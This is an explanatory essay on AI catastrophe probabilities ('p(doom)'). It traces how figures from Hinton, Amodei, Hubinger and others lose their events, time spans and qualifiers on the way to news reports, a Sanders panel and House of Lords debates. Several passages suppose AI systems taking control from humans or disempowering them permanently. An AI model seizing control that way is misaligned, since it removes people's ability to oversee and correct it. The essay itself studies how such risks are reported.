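# How AI catastrophe probabilities reach the press and lawmakers, and how to report them

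## What an AI catastrophe probability says, and the route it takes

An AI catastrophe probability, informally called p(doom) ("p" for probability), is a number, usually a percentage, for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a largely online movement interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI, and became more widely known in 2023. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and calls any figure a wild guess.

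Reporters print these figures, campaign groups collect them in lists, and lawmakers repeat them. They often leave out the outcome the speaker had in mind, the period the figure covers, a condition the speaker attached, or the speaker's admission that the number was a guess.

### Subjective probability and measured rates

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) for how strongly a person expects an event. A road death rate, by contrast, is calculated by dividing deaths by miles driven. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the year's deaths at 36,640. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives the rate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. These are early estimates,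 but they are of things people can count, so a sceptic can later check them against the final records.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a matter of theoretical argument and expert judgement, with no past cases of human extinction to draw on and no standard method. Each person making an estimate weighs how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to make it do what its builders intend, and how well governments will cope. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with rain forecasts and plane-crash odds, which rest on long records.

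She is right that the record is missing, but the number is still informative. Someone who says 10% rather than 0.1% has told you something about what they expect, and probably about which precautions they would pay for. But they have not measured anything, which the percent sign makes easy to forget.

### What counts as doom

*The AI Risk Spectrum* names three outcomes that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI catastrophe: human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas most people might go on living under permanent disempowerment, or loss of control, in which AI systems run the world and people cannot take it back. A collapsed civilisation, by contrast, might recover.

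The technical term "existential catastrophe" also covers more than extinction. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," as quoted in a reader's comment on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*. By that definition, a permanent AI takeover counts even if nobody dies.

News outlets don't use a single definition of p(doom) either. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) destroys humanity. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that some people use the term to mean literal extinction and others include collapse or loss of control.

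Amodei's estimate may describe the vaguest outcome on record. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not say what would happen or by when. He was probably speaking loosely, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for anything in between.

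Others then gave their own accounts of what Amodei's 25% referred to. Axios described the question as whether AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the figure as covering a range of outcomes, including serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems a society depends on. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked it to job losses and security risks. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The report links to the Axios article, in which Amodei mentions neither extinction nor decades.

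Even careful speakers leave the event partly undefined. The AI researcher Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what else is similarly bad. The probability depends heavily on which outcomes are included. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, gave median estimates of 9% and 1%. Reporting their catastrophe figure as their extinction figure would overstate the latter by a factor of nine.

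### The parts of a complete estimate

A complete estimate has eight parts. The table compares them with two real figures, Amodei's remark and a forecast from the Automated AI Risk Outlook. The Outlook is a dashboard where the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the combined forecasts of four AI models.

| Part | Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard | Amodei, as Axios reported him |
|---|---|---|
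| Event: the outcome the number is about | A catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Time span: the period within which it must happen for the forecast to come true | By the end of 2050 | None |
| Condition: anything that has to happen first | None for the main figure | None |
| Number or range | 6%, with single models between 1.5% and 7.5% | 25% |
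| Confidence: how good the evidence and reasoning are | No rating | No rating |
| Basis: where the number comes from | The models' own forecasts; an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test in July 2026 | None |
| Date | 10 September 2026 | 17 September 2025 |
| Whose view | The median of four AI models | His own |

A qualifier is any part of a statement that limits how its number can be read: the event, the time span, a condition, a range, or words such as "I personally think". Amodei gave his figure with almost no qualifiers, so a reporter had few to preserve.

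The time span affects the probability more than people tend to expect. For one event, on one day, the dashboard's models gave 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last figure is more than a thousand times the first, and only the deadline changed. The time span is also easy to misreport. In her complaint about bad numbers, Shendruk quotes a researcher's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

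A reported forecast needs a date because forecasts change. The economist and columnist Tim Harford gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as less than 5%, while the institute's launch post gives 6%. The institute updates the dashboard regularly, so both may have been correct when written, but *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives no date for its figure, so a reader can't tell. The column does explain why a forecast needs a defined event and a deadline, a point Harford borrows from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasters. A prediction of "a currency crisis" sounds authoritative until someone asks what would count as one, and by when. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to something observable, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting works less well when the prediction is that everyone dies, since nobody would be left to check it. The dashboard partly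 addresses this by also forecasting smaller losses, which survivors could check.

### Conditional and overall probability

A conditional probability is the probability of an event if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would change the chances of a stock market crash.

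With AI the usual "if" is the building of superintelligence. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if superintelligence arrives this century, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in that time, and sees no risk from AI otherwise. The overall probability adds up the two possible worlds, each weighted by how likely it is (the upright bar means "given"):

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe | no superintelligence) × P(no superintelligence)

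= 0.10 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.05

So the overall figure is 5%. If the researcher also saw a 2% risk from weaker AI in a world without superintelligence, that would add 0.02 × 0.50, raising the total to 6%. If superintelligence were 90% likely and there were no other risk, the overall figure would be 9%.

Two people with identical views can therefore report different probabilities, such as 10% with the "if" and 5% without it. People who give the same figure can also disagree about nearly everything, because "p(doom)" can refer to many different questions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of them: whether AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King wants people to drop the term altogether.

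The condition can also be about what people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic of the well-known voices, wants the probability of doom stated for a given course of action. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests that people name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, which would show more of how they think things work. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave conditions but no number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and as saying that most people could die if control were lost. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its builders intend. Christiano's second claim depends on the first, and he is more certain about losing control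 than about the deaths that might follow.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a civilisation-scale catastrophe and an existential outcome as separate events. By the same arithmetic, the chance of both is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance of the existential outcome given that catastrophe, whether or not the two are independent. Humanity could also lose its say over its future through slow institutional change, without a catastrophe. That route needs its own probability, which is added to the first to give the total chance of an existential outcome.

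### Likelihood, confidence and kinds of uncertainty

Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. Suppose a weather service with decades of records and a newly arrived tourist looking at the sky both give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The weather service's figure deserves high confidence and the tourist's very little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and several intelligence agencies report likelihood and confidence separately. They also use calibrated language, a fixed list of words that each stand for a published range of probabilities. People who state a p(doom) rarely separate likelihood from confidence or use calibrated language.

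It also matters whether a probability reflects randomness or ignorance. The next roll of a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, and studying the die won't improve that estimate. If a coin has already landed under someone's hand, an onlooker should still give heads a 50% chance, but lifting the hand would settle it. Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe resembles the covered coin. Nobody knows yet whether today's methods for controlling AI will work on far more capable systems, but researchers might be able to find out.

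A bare percentage doesn't show whether it is a measured risk or a guess made under great uncertainty. Axios reports that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster before takeoff. Their reading is understandable, because engineers state measured risks in the same form and usually nobody has explained that this number means something else. Some formal methods give a lower and an upper figure, called Belief and Plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much is unknown.

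### From a remark to a legislature

A figure usually starts in an interview, a social media post or a survey. A news report shortens it, and the headline shortens it again. Campaigners copy it into lists, leaflets and open letters. A lawmaker, or somebody briefing one, then finds it in the press or the campaign material and uses it in a question or a speech. Not every figure passes through every stage, and some travel very fast. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers posted warnings on X on a Tuesday, and by the next day Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) was reporting that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on senators to meet about the danger.

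An AI catastrophe probability nearly always starts with one of three kinds of source. The most common is one person's statement, which is evidence of what that person thought on that day. Another is a survey, which measures the views of the people who answered it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The median is the middle answer; a minority of very high answers can pull the mean well above it. Organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience an adapted version of the question before the talk, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different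 and more than two years had passed, so the gap between the two means can't be attributed to any one cause.

The remaining kind is a forecasting tournament, such as the 2022 one with the superforecasters. Its organisers recruit people partly for their track record and ask them many precisely worded questions, including some that events will settle within a few years. This gives some check on the forecasters, but nobody can yet score their answers about 2100.

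A single-source estimate rests on one person, one survey or one study, however many places repeat it. Amodei's 25% is one man's judgement, even if a thousand articles quote it or he repeats it himself. Repetition can look like corroboration, especially once a number appears in academic work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) took the expert figures for their scenarios of growth and extinction from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They acknowledge that their breakdown of those figures into parts is guesswork. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses Wikipedia's list and presents all the entries as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, although its footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which covers "existentially catastrophic outcomes" of any kind. A reader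 who saw a figure in the press, on PauseAI's site, on Wikipedia and in both papers might count five sources for one person's opinion.

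## Tracing one person's number back to what was said

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and politicians often quote his estimate of the danger. In the usual version, Hinton gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He has said something close to that. He has also said 10%, 20%, more than 50%, and "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". Anyone who wants to quote him has to find out which number went with which question, and the same procedure works for other people's figures:

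1. Find the earliest recording or full transcript in which the speaker gives the figure. A news story is second best, because the reporter has already chosen what to keep.
2. Copy out the question as well as the answer. Interviewers often supply the event, and sometimes the number too, and the speaker only agrees.
3. Fill in the eight parts of a complete estimate, leaving blank any that the speaker didn't give.
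4. Do the same for every later version, and mark each part that somebody dropped, added or replaced.
5. Before calling a difference a mistake, check whether the speaker said something different on another day.

People tend to skip the last step, and with Hinton it changes the verdict on several reports.

### What Hinton said, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, said the chances were between naught and 100%, added that it was "not inconceivable", and declined to say more. A range from 0 to 100% rules nothing out, so he was declining to give a number. The exchange is in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a transcript that a reader posted after seeing news stories use the phrase without its context. That reader couldn't tell from the transcript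 whether Hinton put the chance above even 1%.

He did give a number in February 2024, in an interview with the Financial Times before a lecture at Oxford. He said that "if I were advising governments," he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. This remark is more complete than most because it includes an event, a time span and a number. But its opening words are easy to skip, and they matter because someone deciding what to tell a government may choose a figure that is easier to defend than their own.

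Four months later Hinton more or less confirmed that he was doing this. At a public question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said he thought the risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and a figure that took account of everyone he knew would be "sort of 10 to 20%".

Forecasters call a figure like Hinton's 50% an independent impression, meaning it comes from a person's own reasoning. His 10 to 20% is an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to people who disagree. Both are honest answers, but mixing them causes errors. If ten experts have each moved towards the others' views, averaging their published figures counts the same opinions several times and makes the experts seem to agree more than they do.

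In December 2024, the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance. According to the Guardian, he answered "Not really" and gave 10 to 20%. When the guest editor, former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that the number was going up, Hinton replied "If anything". Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) reported that he had "upped" his earlier 10% and shortened the odds of AI destroying humanity within 30 years.

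Hinton may not have changed his mind at all. He had already used 10 to 20% in June. The period had also grown from 20 years to 30, and a longer period gives a higher probability even if the danger in each year stays the same. A 10% chance over 20 years leaves a 90% chance of getting through, so at a constant yearly risk the chance over 30 years is

1 − 0.90^(30/20) ≈ 0.146

or about 15%, the middle of the range he gave on the radio. The yearly risk is surely not constant, but the sum shows that the two figures are compatible.

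In April 2025, again on CBS, Hinton talked about a different event, in which AI systems get much smarter than people and take control. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* gives the fullest printed version of his remarks. Hinton said experts could agree that the probability was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. He then said he happened to agree with Elon Musk on a 10 to 20% chance "that these things will take over", and called this a "wild guess". TechSpot prints the same remark in slightly different words, so at least one of the two quotations isn't exact, which is a good reason to check the recording.

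CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* includes the 10 to 20% figure and the takeover, but the broadcaster itself left out the "wild guess" and the range from 1 to 99%. A reporter who worked from that page had no way of knowing how unsure Hinton was.

Three months later, the interviewer Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that he seemed from his public comments to put the risk of a catastrophe for humanity at about 20% in the next 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, adding that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". Thompson supplied the event, the number and the period, so Hinton's agreement is weaker evidence of his view than a figure he had volunteered would be. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) mixes up the speakers' names, but the meaning is clear. Thompson and Hinton also clarified what the 20%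 applied to, with more care than most interviews take. Hinton had been comparing AI to a tiger cub that grows up, and they agreed on a 20% chance that it "devours all of us", rather than a certainty that it devours a fifth of us.

### What later reports changed

Later reports usually describe the event as extinction. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. In September 2026, Axios referred to extinction without giving a time period. Fortune reported a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humans "after the development of superintelligence".

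None of these versions names the interview behind it, so we can't conclude that reporters swapped takeover for extinction. In 2024 Hinton had talked about AI wiping out humanity, and in July 2025 about it devouring everyone. Extinction within three decades is a fair match for reports of the BBC exchange. It would be wrong only as an account of the April 2025 interview, where Hinton spoke of takeover. People might survive a takeover, although his tiger comparison suggests he did not assume they would.

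The condition in Fortune's version is harder to explain. If Hinton's 10 to 20% applied only once superintelligence existed, his overall probability would probably be lower. In April 2025 he gave a single probability that AI would both become much smarter than people and then take control.

| Version | Event | Time span | Number | What Hinton or the report added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS interview, March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity (interviewer's words) | None | 0 to 100% | "Not inconceivable" |
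| Financial Times, February 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% | What he would tell governments |
| METR session, June 2024 | "The existential threat" | None | Over 50%, or 10 to 20% | His own view, or allowing for other people's |
| BBC Radio 4, December 2024, as reported | AI destroys humanity | 30 years | 10 to 20% | "Not really" a change |
| CBS interview, April 2025, in Nolan | AI takes over | None | 10 to 20% | "Wild guess"; between 1 and 99% |
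| The same interview, in CBS News | AI takes control | "Eventually" | 10 to 20% | Nothing |
| Digital Watch, July 2025 | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years | 20% | "Gut feelings" |
| Snoswell and colleagues, October 2025 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10 to 20% | Nothing |
| Fortune | AI wipes out humans | None | 10 to 20% | A condition: after superintelligence |
| Axios, September 2026 | Human extinction | None | 10 to 20% | Nothing |

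Some of this reporting made Hinton sound more alarmed than he is. Reports sometimes replaced takeover with extinction, and the later ones left out that he kept calling the number a guess, which made him sound more confident. But the reporting understated how likely he thought the outcome was. A reader who takes 10 to 20% as Hinton's personal belief gets less than half the figure he gave for that belief in 2024.

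Campaigners have instead quoted the higher number. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" but leaves out the 10 to 20% he offered moments later. The quotation is accurate, since the page presents the number as his personal estimate, but readers would not learn that Hinton thinks it more sensible to give a lower number in public. Anyone quoting the METR session should give both numbers, which fit in one sentence.

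### The figure at Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders put Hinton's figure to four researchers during a livestreamed panel at the US Capitol (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI*, 2026). The physicist Max Tegmark of MIT and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online from China.

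Even the date and nature of this event take some checking. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, the source of a transcript, dates it to 30 April, probably because it was already 7 a.m. that Thursday in China, but calls the day a Friday. The website Citizen Portal published several AI-written summaries. One, *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), dated 1 May, describes a hearing of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, with committee members questioning witnesses. Another, *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), dated 30 April, describes a panel that Sanders convened.

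The second description is right. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) announced a discussion led by Sanders that Wednesday evening, and in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders wrote that he had "convened" the scientists. He is the committee's senior minority member, which may be why the event looked like committee business. The difference matters when quoting the panel because "experts testified to a Senate committee" suggests an official inquiry with members from both parties, and this was one senator's event with guests he had chosen. The summaries also misreport who spoke. *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), another Citizen Portal summary, leaves Tegmark unnamed and splits Zeng into two people, "Doctor Zhang" and "Doctor Tsai".

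Sanders opened by quoting Hinton as giving a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out". He then asked the panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating the chance that AI "wipes out humanity". He didn't mention a time period, that the figure was a guess, or that it allowed for other people's opinions. He also didn't ask whether the figure was too low or where it came from.

Tegmark said the experts were "sugarcoating it". He said the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it" is probably a lot higher than 20% if companies go ahead with completely unregulated AI. That is a different event from the one in the question, since people could survive the end of civilisation, and his estimate applies only if AI is unregulated. A report that Tegmark thinks Hinton's extinction figure is too low would compare answers to two different questions, though it is a natural reading of the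 exchange.

Krueger immediately corrected the record, telling Sanders that Hinton himself believes the risk is more like 50% and lowers his estimate only because of what other experts think. Krueger's own figure was above 50% "if we don't do anything". Sanders replied, "That is very comforting," and moved on. Legislators rarely hear a qualifier once it has been dropped, and Sanders heard this one only because a guest happened to know about it.

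Zeng agreed that there was a serious danger but gave no number. When Xue's turn came, Sanders asked about international cooperation instead. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists agreed the warnings, including Hinton's 10 to 20%, were not overstated, but in the transcript's round of answers only three of them addressed that question.

Hinton was due to speak to senators himself on 16 September 2026, at a briefing that Sanders organised. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the session was to be closed to the public. Senators could ask him what the number meant, but without a record of what he said, nobody else can check whether they later quote it accurately.

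### Amodei's figure in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron told a House of Lords committee on 8 January 2026 that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of "AI destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Hansard (2026), the official record of the UK Parliament, shows that he thanked ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech. No other speaker questioned the figure, and the minister's reply didn't mention it.

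The range is genuine. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Such a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily destroy humanity. A war or an engineered plague that ruined most countries and left a billion people alive would fit Amodei's words but not Lord Fairfax's.

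Amodei had given a vaguer version a few months earlier, in July 2023. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that an interviewer asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In the same session he had called existential risk "the extreme end" of his long-term worries, so "go wrong" probably covered more than extinction, although he didn't say how much more.

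By September 2025, Amodei's range had become a single figure, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios wrote that he had also given 25% in the past, but that was only the top of his earlier range. Axios also described its own question differently in two places. In the article, the question was about AI destroying humanity, but in a social media post, which TechRadar reproduces, it was about the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

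A year later Axios quoted Amodei's words correctly but put them straight after Hinton's and Musk's figures, in a passage about researchers who share a fear of extinction. A reader would reasonably take all three as answers to the same question. A much-copied online list attaches Amodei's 2023 range to the date of his 2025 interview, so it records him as saying "10-25%" on a day when he said 25%.

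As with Hinton, the errors don't all exaggerate the risk. Lord Fairfax described a worse event than Amodei had, but he also used the older range, most of which is below Amodei's latest figure.

Two peers also cited Hinton's warnings in the Lords debate on 8 January, but neither gave a number. On 29 January, in a debate on a moratorium on superintelligence, Lord Strasburger quoted Hinton's joke about being glad to be 76, but cited a survey for the probability. According to Hansard, he said a majority of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He probably meant the survey for which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts that share at 48%, just short of a majority.

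### An assumption that became an estimate

Sometimes the original number was never presented as a forecast. In 2016 news stories repeated a claim from a report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with worldwide disasters, that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. The report took its extinction risk from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used a figure of 0.1% a year.

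The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the review, had to decide how much the welfare of people in the distant future should count against the cost of cutting emissions now. He argued that people should not count for less because they are born later. The only reason he accepted for giving them slightly less weight was that they might never exist. His model therefore needed a yearly chance of extinction, and he assumed 0.1% rather than adding up the separate risks from dangers such as asteroids, pandemics or AI.

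If the risk is 0.1% every year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each one. To last a century it has to survive a hundred years in a row:

P(extinction within 100 years) = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

Compounded over a century, a 0.1% annual risk comes to 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can only die out once. The comparison with cars is arithmetically correct. The 36,640 US road deaths estimated for 2025, in a population of roughly 340 million, come to about 0.011% a year, or a ninth of Stern's figure. But unlike the road rate, which comes from counting deaths, Stern's figure is an assumption that his economic model required.

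Compounding makes Stern's figure more misleading, because 9.5% looks measured in a way that the round 0.1% doesn't. Stern's figure was an assumption about extinction from any cause, made years before the current worries about AI. But 9.5% is close to Hinton's 10 to 20%, so someone who found the two side by side might wrongly think that economists and AI researchers had reached similar answers independently.

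### What a ranked list leaves out

Ranking people from calm to terrified by their p(doom) values means little, though a list of those values encourages it. The entries on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page show why, because they helpfully include people's own words.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind would tie at 20%, but Bengio was talking about AI turning out "catastrophic", while Krakovna was answering a question about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100. Paul Christiano could go in two places, because in 2023 he gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, could also go in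 two places, depending on the date of the estimate, because he gave about 20% and then, two years later, more than 80%.

In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of catastrophe in the year after something like human-level AI arrives at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The online list that misdated Amodei's range dates this answer to May 2025, which is when someone looked up the page. A reader would take it for a recent opinion from a man running AGI research at Google, but he gave it more than a decade before ChatGPT.

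Estimates can change order when they are converted to the same time span. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within ten years was over 10%. By number alone, that ranks below Hinton's 20% for 20 years, or level with it at best. But at a constant yearly risk, 10% in ten years becomes 19% in twenty and 27% in thirty, so Hubinger may well be more worried than Hinton.

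A footnote on the website gives a reason Yudkowsky wants each probability tied to a course of action. One person may give a high number because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think governments could prevent it but won't. The two would give a lawmaker opposite advice. According to the footnote, if readers assume that everyone with a high number is in despair, the numbers could help bring about a preventable disaster. Asking each person for two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't, would avoid the confusion. Krueger's "if we don't do anything" covered only the second case.

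The footnote still presents the numbers as evidence that experts "throughout the field" are reporting an emergency, but the list can't support that claim. Everyone quoted on the page had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The list omits Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and considers the danger negligible.

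## Checking a number in breaking news and at a hearing

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted on X an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. His figure was altered within two days, whereas reporters and politicians took years to alter Geoffrey Hinton's and Dario Amodei's. One website soon credited the number to a different man and gave a different deadline, and a petition to Congress later credited it to "AI insiders". The original post was public and a few sentences long, so anyone repeating the number could have checked it.

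### Two posts with two deadlines

The episode began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Coxon, 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an AI model. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, "by the end of the decade." He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

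Hubinger replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans ..." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* also reports a follow-up post in which Hubinger called the risk from today's Claude models low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said this was coming faster than expected.

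Coxon gave no probability. He reported what other people believe "could" happen, and someone can honestly say "could" whether they put the chance at 1% or 60%. Hubinger wrote "we" when he agreed that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" when he gave the number, so the number is only his own estimate. His "more than 10%" is also a minimum, so it might mean 11% or 50%.

The deadlines differ too. Most people writing about Coxon's post took the end of the decade to mean 2030, whereas ten years from Hubinger's post runs to September 2036. Because Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, a reader in a hurry could easily join his number to Coxon's date, and that makes a much bolder forecast. Take Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years and assume the same risk every year. The 4.3 years to the end of 2030 would then carry a risk of

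1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4%. Anyone who reports 10% by 2030 has more than doubled that. The early years may deserve even less, since Hubinger considers today's models low-risk and presumably expects most of the danger later.

The date of Hubinger's reply depends on the time zone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates it to the day after Coxon's post. X builds each post's ID number from the time of posting, and according to the two IDs, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. It was still Tuesday evening in California and already Wednesday in Europe, so either date is defensible.

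### What the large news organisations kept

Most of the reports did well. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quoted each man with his own deadline and kept "I personally think". Axios wrote "in his view" and kept the ten-year time frame. The BBC's report, which Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, opened with what Hubinger "believes" and immediately added his view that existing models pose a low risk. It also said he had not explained how AI might attack humanity, so readers knew he had given no basis for the figure.

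NDTV said explicitly that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, but the line under its headline calls him a "company official", which weakens that distinction.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time span in its headline or summary, so someone who read only those might have thought the figure covered next year or the rest of history. CBS and the BBC also both combined "chance" with "could". Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone and then gave the probability that it will. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone means a 10% chance that this is possible at all, which is a weaker claim. Few people read it literally, but "a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans" is accurate and just as short.

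Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected to the number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate. The coverage only partly supports his argument. Reuters, the BBC, Axios and NDTV all presented the figure as one man's belief. But they also gave the man's job title, as they had to, and readers can't tell from "he believes" whether the belief rests on measurements.

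People who report a percentage carefully often overlook the qualifiers in the sentences around it. Stanciuc's article discusses what such a probability is and is not, but it overstates Hubinger's position by calling him "a serving executive". It also drops the "yet" and the "clearly" from Hubinger's statement when it reports that his employer has no plan and is not on a path to finding one.

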